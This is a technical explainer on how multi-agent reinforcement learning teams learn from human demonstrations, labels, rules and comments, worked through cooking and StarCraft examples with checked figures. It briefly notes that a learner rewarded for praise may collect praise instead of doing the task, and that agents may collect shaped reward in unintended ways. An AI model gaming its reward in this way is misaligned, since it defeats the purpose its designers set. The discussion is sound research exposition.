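The actions that teammates learn from demonstrations have to fit together. Suppose half of the recorded pairs of cooks passed each other on the left and half on the right. If each cook clones only its own side of the recordings, each independently goes left half the time, and they collide on half of all passes, although no recorded pair collided. Joint behaviour cloning, which Tang and colleagues analyse, avoids this by training one policy that maps the state to an action for every agent. It learns only left-left and right-right because those are the only combinations in the data. But the team then needs a central controller or a communication channel to agree on a joint action and each cook's part in it.

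One agent's mistake also puts its teammates in unfamiliar situations. If a cook puts a plate down in the corridor, the other two face an obstacle they have never seen anyone deal with. Larger teams make more mistakes too. A cook who makes a mistake on 1% of steps has an 82% chance of getting through 20 steps without a mistake, while a team of three such cooks has a 55% chance.

Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2024) note in *Enabling Multi-Robot Collaboration from Single-Human Guidance* that the number of experts needed to supply demonstrations typically grows in proportion to the number of agents, and that differences in the experts' skill make the recordings uneven.

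### Working out who plays which role

Recordings of a team often don't show which job each member was doing. In a soccer match, the left defender may swap positions with a teammate during an attack, and another match will have different players. Training a policy for the left defender requires examples of left defending, regardless of which player was doing it.

Le, Yue and colleagues (2017), in *Coordinated Multi-Agent Imitation Learning*, treat the roles as hidden variables and infer them from the movements. Their human input was tracking data from professional soccer, and the task was to imitate the defending team, given the movements of the ball and the attackers. The algorithm repeats four steps:

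1. A statistical model of the roles assigns each recorded trajectory to a role.
2. One policy for each role trains on the trajectories with that role.
3. The policies play through the sequences themselves.
4. The role model updates its parameters from the movements that result.

The algorithm looks for an assignment of roles that makes the players' movements easier to predict, without being given definitions or names for the roles.

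The second step also prepares each policy for its teammates' mistakes. All the policies predict their next moves, and each policy's next input contains its teammates' predicted positions instead of the real players' positions. The training error is the difference between each predicted move and the real player's move. At first the policies predict only a few steps before the algorithm corrects them, because the recorded moves become a poor guide once the simulated play has drifted from the real match. As the predictions improve, the policies predict more steps between corrections.

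Inferring the roles reduced the imitation loss substantially compared with conventional methods. This means the simulated defenders moved more like real ones, but not necessarily that they would stop more attacks.

### Inferring a reward from behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward that would explain the demonstrators' behaviour. The algorithm first looks for a reward function under which the demonstrators score much better than the learners. The learners then train on that reward by ordinary reinforcement learning, and the algorithm looks for a new reward function under which the demonstrators still score much better. If it can no longer find one, the learners are behaving like the demonstrators.

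Adversarial imitation replaces the search for a reward with a classifier, called the discriminator. The discriminator estimates the probability that an action came from a demonstrator, and the learners earn more reward when that estimate is higher. Song and colleagues extended this method to several agents in 2018. The designer can give each agent its own discriminator or use one for the team's joint action. A discriminator that is given only one cook's actions can't detect that the cook went left while its partner went right, since each move is normal by itself. A joint discriminator can detect the mismatch, but its score is a shared reward, which brings back the credit assignment problem.

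In both methods, the learners train in the environment, so they experience the consequences of their own mistakes. Tang and colleagues show that the return lost by joint inverse reinforcement learning grows only in proportion to εH. For an error ε of 1% over H = 100 steps, εH is 1, while εH² is 100. Training this way requires a simulator or a safe place to practise, and a great deal of computing, because the reinforcement learning has to run again for each new reward function.

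### Why a perfect copy can leave agents a reason to deviate

These guarantees assume that every agent follows the learned policy. Tang and colleagues ask what happens if the agents can refuse. They have in mind something like a navigation app that learns from past recommendations how to route a group of drivers. A driver in a hurry may ignore a slow route.

They compare two ways of measuring how good the copy is. The value gap is the largest amount of return that any agent loses under the learned policy compared with the demonstrator's, if everyone obeys. Regret is the most that any one agent could gain by deviating while the others obey:

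regret = max over agents *i* and deviations φ of [Jᵢ(agent *i* follows φ) − Jᵢ(everyone obeys)].

Here Jᵢ is agent *i*'s expected total reward, and a deviation is a rule for replacing recommended actions with others. The regret gap is the learned policy's regret minus the demonstrator's. When regret is zero, the recommendations form a correlated equilibrium. This is like a Nash equilibrium, except that a shared source of recommendations, such as a traffic light, can coordinate the agents.

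The two gaps are always equal for a single agent. With two or more agents, the value gap can be zero even when the regret gap is large. Tang and colleagues prove this with a game in which two agents share a reward and each has three actions, A, B and C.

- At the start, the demonstrator recommends A to both agents. This takes them along a path that earns nothing.
- If agent 1 plays B instead, they enter a side room that does not appear in the demonstrations.
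- In the side room, the demonstrator would recommend C to both agents. The learned policy has no data about the room and recommends A to both.
- If agent 1 now plays B while agent 2 plays A, they reach a path that earns 1 point per step. If agent 2 plays C, they do not.

If both agents obey, the learned policy does what the demonstrator did and earns the same return. But suppose agent 1 deviates by playing B twice. Under the demonstrator, agent 2 would play C in the side room and the deviation would earn nothing. Under the learned policy, agent 2 plays A there, and in a game with H = 20 the deviation earns 18 points. The demonstrator's regret is therefore 0 and the learned policy's is 18. More recordings of the same kind would not help, because none of them would show the side room.

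Because the reward is shared, agent 2 would also gain 18 points if agent 1 deviated, so the team would be better off in this game. For cooperative agents like the cooks, the result mainly suggests that demonstrated behaviour may not last, since cooks that continue to learn by reinforcement after imitating people may abandon what they were shown. Deviation is more clearly harmful when agents' interests differ, as when one driver's short cut delays everyone else.

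A regret gap of zero doesn't guarantee that the team earns the same return as its demonstrators, either. If keeping left and keeping right are both stable conventions but one is faster, a team can learn the slower convention from people who use the faster one, and no agent will gain by switching alone.

Closing the regret gap requires knowing what the demonstrator would do in situations that only a deviation can reach. One way to know this is to have demonstrations that cover every state. If the demonstrator visits each state with a frequency of at least β, and a single step can reduce the total reward by at most *u*, the regret gap for joint behaviour cloning is at most proportional to εuH/β. This bound is weak if some states are rare, since a β of 0.001 multiplies εuH by a thousand. Inverse reinforcement learning has the same bound, so practice in the environment no longer gives it an advantage.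 Tang and colleagues remove the 1/β factor with the MALICE algorithm, which gives more weight to demonstrated states that deviating agents would visit often.

Their other algorithm, BLADES, doesn't need full coverage, but asks the demonstrator what to do in the states that each deviation leads to. This quickly becomes impossible with a live person, because a cook with five actions has 5⁵ = 3,125 possible deviation rules for one state, and the number multiplies with every further state. A person could answer for only a few likely deviations. The work is entirely theoretical, and Tang and colleagues leave practical versions of both algorithms to others.

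### One person playing every seeker

Ji and colleagues had a single person demonstrate teamwork by switching between agents in a game of hide-and-seek and taking control of whichever one needed help. The person clicked where the selected agent should go, while the others kept following a hand-written rule. The clicks served as commands during the game and as demonstrations afterwards. Because the rule was fixed, the other agents' behaviour did not shift while the person was demonstrating, and the person had to attend to only one agent at a time.

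In the simulated game, seekers have two minutes to catch every hider in a 50-metre square with five obstacles. The hiders move at 8 metres per second and the seekers at 5, so a seeker that simply chases a hider will rarely catch it. The hiders follow a hand-written rule for escaping, even from corners. Each seeker sees hiders up to 16 metres away, on a map that also shows its teammates' positions.

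Training had three stages:

1. The researchers recorded 8,000 games in which every seeker followed the hand-written rule, which was to chase the nearest visible hider. The games ranged from one seeker against one hider to four against four.
2. A neural network trained on these recordings to predict, from one seeker's view, where every seeker on the team would be five steps later. Since the seekers look identical, the network listed the teammates in order of distance. This is a simpler answer to the problem of unlabelled roles than Le and colleagues' role model.
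3. The researchers froze the part of the network that interprets the image. They trained the final layers to choose the seeker's own target, first on the rule's games and then on 100 games with human guidance, which lasted 40 minutes in total. Half of each batch of guided data came from the person's interventions and half from moments when the rule was in control, so that the seekers would not forget how to chase.

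The first stage only collected data, and the other two used behaviour cloning with a squared-error loss. The seekers never received a reward or learned by trial and error, so the results concern imitation in a team rather than reinforcement learning. These are the success rates in simulation, in per cent:

| How the seekers chose their moves | Human guidance | 2 seekers, 1 hider | 3 seekers, 3 hiders | 4 seekers, 4 hiders |
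|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written rule | No | 31.6 | 36.4 | 48.7 |
| Copied the rule, one step ahead | No | 17.1 | 12.0 | 19.1 |
| Copied the rule, five steps ahead | No | 71.8 | 66.4 | 81.3 |
| Copied the rule, five steps ahead, then fine-tuned | Yes | 64.7 | 66.0 | 80.7 |
| Predicted the whole team, then fine-tuned | Yes | 78.7 | 86.0 | 94.2 |
| Mixed team: some copied five steps ahead, others predicted the whole team | For some seekers | 89.3 | 83.1–86.2 | 92.0–93.6 |

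Ji and colleagues report as their main result a success rate of 84.2% for three seekers against three hiders, compared with 36.4% for the rule. Their detailed results give 86.0% for the best unmixed team. They also claim an improvement of "up to 58%" without stating which comparison they mean. It most likely refers to two seekers against one hider, where the mixed team's 89.3% exceeds the rule's 31.6% by 57.7 points, the largest lead over the rule in any setting. It can't refer to three against three, where the difference is 47.8 points.

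Much of the improvement came before anyone guided the seekers. With three seekers and three hiders, the success rate rose from 36.4% to 66.4% when the seekers learned to head for where the rule would take them five steps later. A seeker that follows the rule runs towards the hider's current position and turns as the hider moves, so a seeker that heads straight for the later position cuts the corner.

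Fine-tuning this policy on the human games did not improve it. The remaining 20 points appeared only when the network had also learned to predict the whole team. How it learned this mattered, since two other designs that used a separate network to predict the teammates reached only 51.3% and 58.2% even with human guidance. Ji and colleagues report no result for whole-team prediction without guidance, so we can't tell how much of the 20 points came from the prediction and how much from the guidance.

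A further experiment gives better evidence that the guidance helped. The researchers paired one seeker that followed the rule with one that had learned from 10, 20 or 40 minutes of guidance. Against two hiders, they report improvements of 29.2%, 46.7% and 59.8% over a partner trained without guidance. These must be relative improvements, because the pair's success rate after 40 minutes was only 56.4%, so it can't have risen by 59.8 percentage points. Converted into success rates, the results are roughly 46%, 52% and 56% against two hiders, and 67%, 71% and 79% against one. Going from 10 to 40 minutes of guidance added about 11 percentage points in both settings.

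The guided seekers also used their teammates' positions. When the researchers erased these from the map, the pair's success rate fell from 78.7% to 66% against one hider and from 56.4% to 48.2% against two. Pairs without guidance did equally well with or without this information.

Tests with small ground robots were less clear. The researchers recorded another 45 minutes of human guidance for a five-metre arena and ran 20 trials in each setting. With three seekers against three hiders, a mixed team succeeded in 16 trials (80%) and the hand-written rule in 11 (55%). If the two were equally good, a difference at least this large would occur about 18% of the time, according to Fisher's exact test. Over all four settings, the mixed teams won 55 or 56 of 80 trials, depending on the mixture, and the rule won 45. The robot results only partly match those in simulation, although Ji and colleagues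 write that they mirror them. Copying the rule five steps ahead gave the largest gain in simulation, but with the robots it won 41 trials, fewer than the rule's 45.

*Teaching Theory of Mind to Robots to Enhance Collaboration* (Kingery, 2025), Duke University's account of the work, attributes the rise from 36% to 84% to 40 minutes of human coaching. It omits the 8,000 recorded games and the 30 points gained without coaching. Kingery reports that the researchers are now extending the method to larger teams and richer forms of input. Other developers are reducing the demonstrator's work by automating part of the team. With four robot arms, for example, one operator can steer some by hand while a planner built on a language model moves the rest. The operator can also correct the planner by voice.

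### Demonstrating actions without messages

The seekers did not need to talk because each could see the others on its map. If walls divided the kitchen, the cook at the chopping board might have to tell the others that the lettuce was ready. A person demonstrating the task would then have to choose, for each cook at every step, both an action and a message in a code that the cooks could use efficiently.

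In MixTURE (Seraj et al., 2023), a person demonstrates only the physical actions, and the agents learn for themselves what to communicate. During training, a second model tries to work backwards from the messages, which pushes the agents to send messages that carry information about what they are doing. In a user study, people reported a lower workload when they did not have to demonstrate communication. But the agents invent their own code, so a person who later joins the team may not understand it.

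### Recorded people as practice partners

Human recordings can also help a team that learns by reinforcement, because an agent can practise with an imitation of people instead of copying them. In 2019, Carroll and colleagues recorded pairs of people playing Overcooked, used behaviour cloning to make a model of a human partner, and then trained an agent by reinforcement learning to score as highly as possible alongside it. This agent generally worked better with live people than agents that had practised only with copies of themselves and had learned to rely on conventions that people did not share.

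A single clone blends everyone in the recordings into an average partner. If half the people always fetch plates and the other half always chop, the clone may switch between the two jobs in a way that no real person would. *Coordination with Humans via Strategy Matching* (2022) groups the recorded teams by strategy, trains a clone on all of them, and then fine-tunes a copy on each group. It uses inverse reinforcement learning to infer what each group values and trains one agent policy for each strategy. When the agent meets a new partner, it must identify the partner's strategy and switch to the matching policy.

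Recordings of two people are useful only if the agent could take the place of one of them. *Mixed-Initiative Human-Robot Teaming under Suboptimality with Online Bayesian Adaptation* (2024) notes that most of this research assumes people and agents have the same abilities and work at the same time. If a robot can lift a heavy pot and its human partner can't, recordings of two people won't contain an example of the robot's job.

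To find out whether an agent fits in with partners it did not train with, researchers have to test it in mixed teams. *Adversarially Guided Self-Play for Adopting Social Conventions* (2020) proposes averaging over every possible mixture. For a team of N, the score is

R̄ = (1/(N − 1)) Σ R(*i* new agents with N − *i* established ones), for *i* = 1 to N − 1.

Suppose a team of three newly trained cooks earns 100 points. A team of one new cook and two established cooks earns 60, and a team of two new cooks and one established cook earns 20. The mixed score is the average of the last two, 40, which shows that the new cooks work less well with established cooks than with each other. Training directly on the mixed score is demanding because the established agents have to take part in every episode. If those agents are people, the only practical option is to replace them with clones for most of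 the training.

### Keeping a learning policy close to human play

An agent that trains with a clone may still learn odd behaviour that happens to work with that clone. Human-regularised learning discourages this by penalising the agent for moving away from how people play. If τ is a policy cloned from people and Q(s, a) is the estimated long-term value of an action, the agent looks for the policy π that maximises

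E[Q(s, a)] − λ KL(π‖τ).

The KL divergence, KL(π‖τ), measures how far π has moved from τ, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. In any one situation, the best policy has a simple form:

π(a|s) is proportional to τ(a|s) × exp(Q(s, a)/λ).

This helps the agent follow conventions. Suppose passing on the left and passing on the right have equal value, but 90% of people pass on the left. Under the formula, the agent also passes on the left 90% of the time. Now suppose passing on the right is worth one point more. With λ = 1, the agent still passes on the left 77% of the time. With λ = 0.2, the value difference counts for more, and the agent passes on the left only 6% of the time.

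Hanabi is a natural test because it depends heavily on such conventions. A hint that two cards are red, for example, may also mean "play the newer one". Agents that train only with each other can develop a private code that confuses a human partner. In 2022, Hengyuan Hu and colleagues combined the penalty with a partner model based on recorded human games. The resulting agent did better with expert human players than an agent trained with a cloned partner but without the penalty.

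The choice of λ matters because the recordings contain people's mistakes as well as their conventions, and a strong penalty preserves both. The formula also excludes any action to which the clone gives zero probability, however valuable, so designers must leave some probability on every action if they want the agents to discover anything the demonstrators did not try. When there are no recordings of people doing the task, a language model can replace the clone as τ.

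## What is policy shaping, and does it work for teams?

In policy shaping, a person labels an agent's action "right" or "wrong", and the algorithm uses the labels to change how likely the agent is to choose that action in the same situation. Judging a task usually takes less skill than demonstrating it. Someone who could not steer three cooks through a narrow corridor may still notice when one of them makes a mistake. Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues introduced the method for a single agent in *Policy Shaping* (2013).

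### From labels to a probability

Suppose a person has labelled one action in one situation several times, with *r* labels saying "right" and *w* saying "wrong". Let C be the probability that any one label is correct. If the action is good, the probability of getting these labels is Cʳ(1 − C)ʷ. If it is bad, the probability is (1 − C)ʳCʷ. Before seeing any labels, the algorithm treats good and bad as equally likely, so Bayes' rule gives

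P(good) = Cʳ(1 − C)ʷ / [Cʳ(1 − C)ʷ + (1 − C)ʳCʷ].

Dividing the top and bottom by Cʷ(1 − C)ʷ leaves only the difference between the two counts, D = r − w:

P(good) = C^D / [C^D + (1 − C)^D].

With C = 0.8 and D = 2, this is 0.64/(0.64 + 0.04), or 0.94. Two "right" labels have the same effect as five "right" and three "wrong". If C is 0.5, the person is guessing and the result stays at 0.5 no matter how many labels they give.

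The derivation assumes that errors are independent. *Policy Shaping With Human Teachers* (Cederborg, Grover and colleagues, 2015) points out that someone who misjudges an action once is more likely to misjudge it again, so ten labels from one person are weaker evidence than the formula implies.

### Combining labels with the agent's own experience

The agent also learns its own probability for each action from the environment's reward. Policy shaping multiplies that probability by the one from the labels, then rescales the products to add up to 1. Suppose a cook's own probabilities are 30% for chopping and 70% for waiting. The person has given chopping two more "right" labels than "wrong" ones, and waiting two more "wrong" than "right". With C = 0.8, the products are 0.3 × 0.94 = 0.28 for chopping and 0.7 × 0.06 = 0.04 for waiting, so after rescaling the cook chops 87% of the time.

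If the algorithm treated each label as reward instead, the designer would have to decide how many points a "right" is worth. At 5 points each, four of them are worth as much as a salad, and the cook may learn to collect praise instead of cooking. Griffith and colleagues found a version of this problem when comparing the two approaches on small versions of Pac-Man and Frogger. A label worth 100 points worked best in Pac-Man, but in Frogger anything above 1 point could trap the agent in an endless loop. Policy shaping doesn't require the designer to choose a point value, only to estimate C, which does not depend on the size of the game. However, policy shaping does not spread a label back to earlier actions, so approving of chopping does not directly teach the cook to fetch the lettuce first.

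Authors use these terms loosely. The survey *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (2019) uses the narrow meaning, in which feedback is a direct label on the policy. Najar and Chetouani use "shaping" for any way of integrating advice into learning. Action biasing, which Knox and Stone developed after TAMER, is one of the methods that fall in between. It turns each label into a number and adds it to the agent's value estimates only when the agent picks an action. This changes the policy without changing the reward, but the designer still has to choose the size of the number.

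### Tests with one agent

Griffith and colleagues simulated the human teacher. They marked the best action in every state by hand, and a program then gave labels with a chosen frequency and accuracy. The table compares the reward collected over 300 games with that of the same learner without a teacher, which scores 0. Negative scores mean the labels reduced the reward.

| Simulated labels | Game | Policy shaping | Action biasing | Labels as reward |
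|---|---|---|---|---|
| After every action, always correct | Pac-Man | 0.77 | 0.58 | 0.54 |
| | Frogger | 0.45 | 0.16 | 0.11 |
| After a tenth of actions, always correct | Pac-Man | 0.21 | 0.16 | 0.14 |
| | Frogger | 0.16 | 0.04 | 0.03 |
| After half of actions, 80% correct | Pac-Man | 0.13 | 0.25 | 0.17 |
| | Frogger | 0.22 | 0.09 | 0.05 |
| After every action, 55% correct | Pac-Man | −0.01 | −0.33 | −0.47 |
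| | Frogger | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.00 |

Policy shaping did best when labels were correct, even if they were rare. With labels that were only 55% correct, it gained almost nothing but avoided the losses that the other methods had in Pac-Man. The comparison favored policy shaping because the researchers gave it the true value of C and tuned the other methods only for perfect labels. In a separate test with labels that were 80% correct, setting the algorithm's C to 0.55 removed most of the benefit. Setting it to 1 sped up learning in these two games, though Griffith and colleagues warn that overestimating C can lead to a worse policy.

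Cederborg and colleagues then replaced the simulated human with 26 volunteers. Each volunteer watched five-minute recordings of Pac-Man and pressed one key for a correct action and another for a bad one. A new agent then learned over 1,000 games with these labels and with C set to 0.7. These are its average scores on two boards:

| Source of labels | Smaller gain board | Larger gain board |
|---|---|---|
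| No teacher | 426 | 354 |
| Simulated human | 444 | 372 |
| Volunteers, told nothing about silence | 462 | 413 |
| Volunteers, told that silence means approval | 447 | 371 |
| Volunteers, told that silence means disapproval | 459 | 410 |

The volunteers' labels worked better than the simulated human's because the simulated human marked only one way to win as right, while the volunteers accepted several. All the agents eventually learned to play these boards perfectly, so the labels affected only how fast they learned.

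The volunteers gave no label for 30% of actions on average. Counting silence as approval made the agent learn faster, even when the researchers had told volunteers that silence would mean the opposite. But this may be because the recorded play was better than random. An agent that treated every recorded action as good also learned faster than one that treated them all as bad.

These tests also avoided credit assignment, which Griffith and colleagues left to future work. Their simulated human always judged the action just taken, and in the recordings Pac-Man paused after every move to give the volunteers time to respond. Pausing would help less with three cooks, because it would show which step a label was for but not which cook.

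### One button for the whole team

Suppose the person judges only the team's joint step, and half of the labels have nothing to do with what agent 1 did. For agent 1, those labels are no better than a coin toss. Its effective C is therefore

0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.65.

With D = 2, the probability that its action is good falls from 0.94 to 0.78. The cook in the earlier example would then chop 60% of the time instead of 87%. If the designer forgets to lower C, the algorithm still calculates 0.94 and gives the labels too much weight.

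Making up for the loss takes many more labels. At C = 0.65, D must reach 5 before the probability is above 0.94 again. Because "right" and "wrong" labels partly cancel, reaching that lead takes about 17 labels on average, compared with about three to reach a lead of 2 at C = 0.8. The problem grows with team size. If each label refers to one of six cooks, the effective C for any one of them is 0.5 + 0.3/6 = 0.55, the accuracy at which the simulated labels stopped helping.

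Even this is optimistic, because labels meant for teammates are not coin tosses. Suppose the other cooks usually do well, so 90% of the labels about them are "right". If agent 3 takes a bad action, such as standing in the corridor, only 20% of the labels about itself will be "right", but 55% of all the labels it receives will be. After 20 labels it will have about two more "right" than "wrong", and the formula will rate standing in the corridor as 78% likely to be good. A better action in the same situation would get far more approval, but agent 3 would have to try it first.

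The obvious remedy is for the person to say which agent each label is for. With two cooks, reaching 0.94 for both in one situation takes about seven separate labels or 17 shared ones, so separate labels save time unless each takes more than about two and a half times as long to give. Labelling a large game can still take many hours. Griffith and colleagues' biggest game, a six-by-six version of Frogger, had 33,360 states. At one label per second, labelling a single action in each state would take over nine hours for one agent and about 28 for three.

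Identical agents could reduce this work by sharing one policy and pooling their labels, so that judging one cook also teaches the others. An algorithm could also reduce it by applying each label to similar situations. *Policy Shaping in Continuous State Spaces*, by Wei, Kessler Faulkner and Thomaz, does this for a single agent with a neural network that predicts from noisy labels whether an action is truly good. In simulated experiments, it matched or beat the alternatives on average. *M3HF*, by Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), instead uses a language model to identify which agent a comment is about, then turns the comments into rewards.

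### What separate labels cannot express

Some mistakes come from a combination of actions, as when two cooks choose different sides of the corridor. A person who approves of both conventions, keeping left and keeping right, gives the two actions the same D for each cook. Multiplying the probabilities of left and right by equal numbers doesn't change which one a cook favors, so the cooks collide as often as before. The volunteers taught a single agent better when they accepted several good strategies, but a team may learn faster from someone who accepts only one.

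Griffith and colleagues had a similar problem with ties. Their experiments used a stricter version of the formula, which assumes each situation has exactly one best action, so approval of one action counts against the others. When several actions were equally good, they took 10 points off the reward for all but one of them. A designer could break the tie between left and right in the same way, but would have to choose the convention in advance.

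Another difficulty is that the formula gives old labels as much weight as new ones. If "wait by the chopping board" has ten more "right" labels than "wrong" at C = 0.8, the odds in its favour are about a million to one. If a change in a teammate's policy then makes waiting a mistake, the person must give ten "wrong" labels just to make the odds even. Giving old labels less weight would help, but the designer would have to guess how quickly the teammates change.

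In a team, silence may also mean that the person wasn't watching. Someone who can watch only one of three cooks at a time gives no feedback on at least two-thirds of their actions. An algorithm that treats silence as approval would count whatever the unwatched cooks did as correct.

### Naming the action instead of judging it

In action advising, the teacher recommends an action instead of judging one the agent has already taken. Advice is more specific, since "fetch a plate" picks out one of a cook's five actions and "wrong" only rules one out. Unlike an override, advice leaves the agent free to do something else. *Newtonian Action Advice* (2018) combined Q-learning with either spoken advice or policy shaping for a single agent.

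Advice can also be only a direction, such as "more to the left". In *CueLearner*, Schiavi, Cramariuc and colleagues (2025) train a neural network on such corrections, then use it in place of the teacher to adjust the agent's actions during exploration. In a simulated navigation task, a four-legged robot needed 350 to 500 corrections. When guided by good-or-bad scores instead, it needed almost ten times as many. Three robots with separate policies would therefore need roughly 10,000 to 15,000 scores, or three to four hours at one per second. Most of the experiments used simulated teachers, but the researchers also trained a navigation policy with human feedback and ran it on a physical robot.

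A teacher who advises a team may see more than the agents do. Suppose a wall hides the lettuce from agent 1, but the teacher can see over it and says "go" when lettuce is ready and "wait" when it isn't. Both pieces of advice are correct, but agent 1 observes the same thing each time, so the "go" and "wait" advice cancels out over many rounds.

*Interactive Distillation for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Cho, Altundas and Gombolay, 2026) identifies this mismatch as one of three obstacles to using a central teacher for agents that act on their own observations. The other two are that a good teacher is hard to train for a complex task and that exploring agents reach situations the teacher has never faced. The paper's solution, HINT, is a hierarchical teacher that interacts with the agents as they learn. This teacher is a trained policy, but a person looking down on the kitchen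 would face the same mismatch.

### Writing rules for a whole team

A person can avoid labelling thousands of actions by writing down general knowledge before training. In *Coordination Guided Reinforcement Learning*, Lau, Lee and Hsu gave a central controller expert rules for coordinating the agents. The rules restricted which joint actions the controller could choose, and the controller learned when to apply them. Such rules can handle the corridor problem that separate labels miss. If two cooks stand at opposite ends of the corridor, one rule can forbid them from entering together while letting either enter alone.

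Strict rules work badly when the knowledge is vague, as in "chop if the board is near", which doesn't define "near". *KoGuN* (2020), a method for single agents, uses fuzzy logic, in which a condition can be partly true. Suppose "the board is near" is true to degree 0.7 and "no one else is chopping" to degree 0.4. A rule that requires both conditions then supports chopping with strength 0.4, the lower of the two.

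In 2024, Liu, Kato and colleagues, in *Integrating Suboptimal Human Knowledge with Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Large-Scale Multiagent Systems*, extended this idea to teams of 5 to 35 StarCraft units. The researchers wrote eight pieces of advice, including "attack the closest enemy", "get close to the ally who is attacking" and "disperse when many agents are crowded together". The system uses them as follows:

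1. Each unit checks the rules against its own observation and gets a set of preferences among its actions from each rule.
2. Trainable weights adjust how much each condition and each rule counts. They all start at 1, so the rules initially apply as written.
3. A neural network combines these preferences with the unit's own value estimates. A second network sets the weights of the first according to what the unit sees, so a unit can follow a rule in one situation and ignore it in another.
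4. During training, a group controller estimates how much each unit wants to cooperate with the others, and gives more weight to the units that many teammates favour.

As in policy shaping, the human input changes the preferences among actions, not the reward. But the system learns how much to trust the rules instead of calculating this from C, as policy shaping does. Each rule refers to what one unit sees, so nobody has to work out which unit it applies to, and the same eight pieces of advice work for 5 units or 35. *Learning Individual Intrinsic Reward in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses similar soft rules for StarCraft units but turns them into a separate reward for each unit.

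Units that followed only the rules won none of their battles. Combined with learning, the same rules improved all three algorithms that the researchers tried, on five maps where the enemy always had more units:

| Units against enemies | Result |
|---|---|
| 5 against 6 | The rules greatly sped up learning |
| 10 against 11 and 18 against 20 | The rules improved learning speed and final performance |
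| 27 against 30 | Independent Q-learning failed without the rules but learned with them |
| 35 against 40 | Independent Q-learning and QMIX, which combines the agents' values during training, both failed without the rules but learned with them |

The researchers ran each combination only three times.

It is less clear how much of the improvement came from human knowledge. In a test with 10 units against 11, the researchers replaced the rules' preferences with random numbers, and the units still did better than with ordinary independent Q-learning. So some of the gain must come from the rest of the system, such as the group controller, which also sped up learning when used without any rules. Liu and colleagues take the result as evidence that the system can filter out bad advice. That may be true, but the result also means that beating independent Q-learning does not prove the advice was useful.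 The better comparison is between real and random preferences, and the units learned faster with the real ones.

The number of rules had a small and uneven effect. Units with one rule learned faster than those with three or five but performed worse in the end, and eight rules gave the best final results. Liu and colleagues write that anyone could supply rules from experience, but they tested only their own. Because every unit used the same rules, the method also assumed that all units were alike.

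Liu, Ren and colleagues later addressed this last limitation in *Reinforcement Learning with Fuzzy Human Attention-Guided Graph for Heterogeneous Multiagent Systems* (2026). They tested teams of mixed units that had rules about which teammates to attend to, such as those with low health. The system uses these rules to decide how strongly each unit's choice depends on its teammates' choices, and adjusts the rules during training. The rules improved performance across StarCraft maps, and noisy versions still helped on the two maps where the researchers tried them.

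Letting agents learn to ignore rules is risky when a mistake could be serious. *A Neuro-Symbolic Approach to Multi-Agent RL for Interpretability and Probabilistic Decision Making* (2024) combines learned and fixed rules for agents that share a limited power supply. Expert estimates of each task's urgency feed into rules whose weights the agents learn. Separate, fixed guard rules forbid an agent to take all the power, or to give itself none while it is working on a task.

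These experiments with rules support only the conclusion that rough knowledge, written once, can help a large team start learning when its agents are free to adjust it. None of them tested a live person labelling a team's actions.

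## How are ratings, comparisons and comments turned into rewards for each agent?

A program can turn a person's ratings, comparisons or comments into extra reward instead of using them for policy shaping. The agents then learn from this reward by ordinary reinforcement learning, and may collect it in ways the person did not intend.

A rating is the simplest to convert because a program can add the score directly to the reward. But people use rating scales differently, and a single score for the whole team leaves the credit assignment problem unsolved. A comparison avoids differences in how people use scales, because the person only says which of two runs was better. A comment can also identify the agent that made a mistake and describe the mistake.

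### From a comment to a reward term

M3HF, Wang and colleagues' method for assigning comments to agents, trains three cooks in a seven-by-seven kitchen. Each cook sees only the five-by-five area around itself and chooses among actions such as "get the onion" that can take several steps. The original reward is 10 points for chopping a vegetable, 200 for delivering the right salad and −0.1 for every step. A wrong delivery also loses points, but the paper gives the penalty as 50 in one place and 5 in another.

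Training goes through these steps:

1. Each cook trains independently by PPO for 5,000 episodes, and then training pauses.
2. A person watches videos of the cooks and comments on them.
3. A language model, GPT-4o, assigns each part of the comment to one cook or to all of them.
4. The language model picks a reward template and fills it in. Some templates reward being close to an object, others taking a certain action or bringing an object into a certain state.
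5. A program adds the new term to that cook's collection of rewards and sets the weights.
6. Training resumes with the weighted sum as the cook's reward.

The person comments at most five times in 25,000 episodes, whereas labelling single actions can take thousands of judgements.

One of the paper's examples is the comment that "the red chef needs to be responsible for getting the onion". The language model gives it to agent 1 and picks the distance template, so the new term is −d, where d is the distance between agent 1 and the onion. The collection now holds two rewards, the original one and this one, so the new term starts with a weight of 1/2. The program multiplies the original reward's weight, which was 1, by a decay factor. If the factor is 0.9, the weights are 0.9 and 0.5, and after rescaling to add up to 1 they are 0.64 and 0.36. Agent 1's reward is then

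0.64 × (original reward) − 0.36 × d.

Five squares from the onion, the new term costs the cook 1.8 points per step. Next to the onion, it costs 0.36.

The program also checks whether the team's return on the original reward has gone up since the comment. If it has, the program adds a small fixed amount to the newest term's weight. Otherwise, it subtracts that amount. If the amount is 0.1, the onion term's weight changes from 0.36 to either 0.46 or 0.26.

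Older terms decay faster, and the original reward is the oldest. With a factor of 0.9 and no other adjustments, its share would fall to 64% after one comment, 44% after two, 31% after three and 21% after four. By the end of training, the cooks' rewards would be derived mainly from comments.

Assigning a comment to the right chef also depends on details outside the language model, such as how its prompt numbers the chefs. In the example, the red chef is agent 1, but the prompt lists the green chef as agent 1 and the rose-coloured chef as agent 2. A mismatch like this could result in the onion being assigned to the wrong chef.

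### What the comments achieved

The hardest kitchen for an uncoordinated team has a partition, so the cooks on either side must pass ingredients across a counter. Wang and colleagues compared versions of their method there on a salad of lettuce, onion and tomato:

| How the system used comments | Average return |
|---|---|
| Comments only at the start of training | 43.1 ± 10.3 |
| Repeated comments, turned into rewards without being split by cook | 45.3 ± 5.2 |
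| Repeated comments, split by cook, without weight adjustment | 68.7 ± 4.1 |
| Full method | 102.7 ± 10.8 |

Independent learning without comments reached 27.4 by the end of training. Timing therefore mattered a great deal, because the person had to see what the cooks were doing wrong. Splitting the comments by cook and adjusting the weights each improved the result further.

Another table in the paper gives the full method a return of 164.8 ± 1.2 on the same task, after only 400 of the 1,000 training iterations. The lower figure, 102.7, may be an average over all of training, but the paper does not say so. The difference matters when comparing the comments with a hand-written reward for picking up or chopping any ingredient, which reached 94.9 ± 10.7 by the end of training with no person watching. The comments clearly beat that reward if the right figure is 164.8, but if it is 102.7, the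 gap is smaller than either result's standard deviation. All these results come from three training runs per method.

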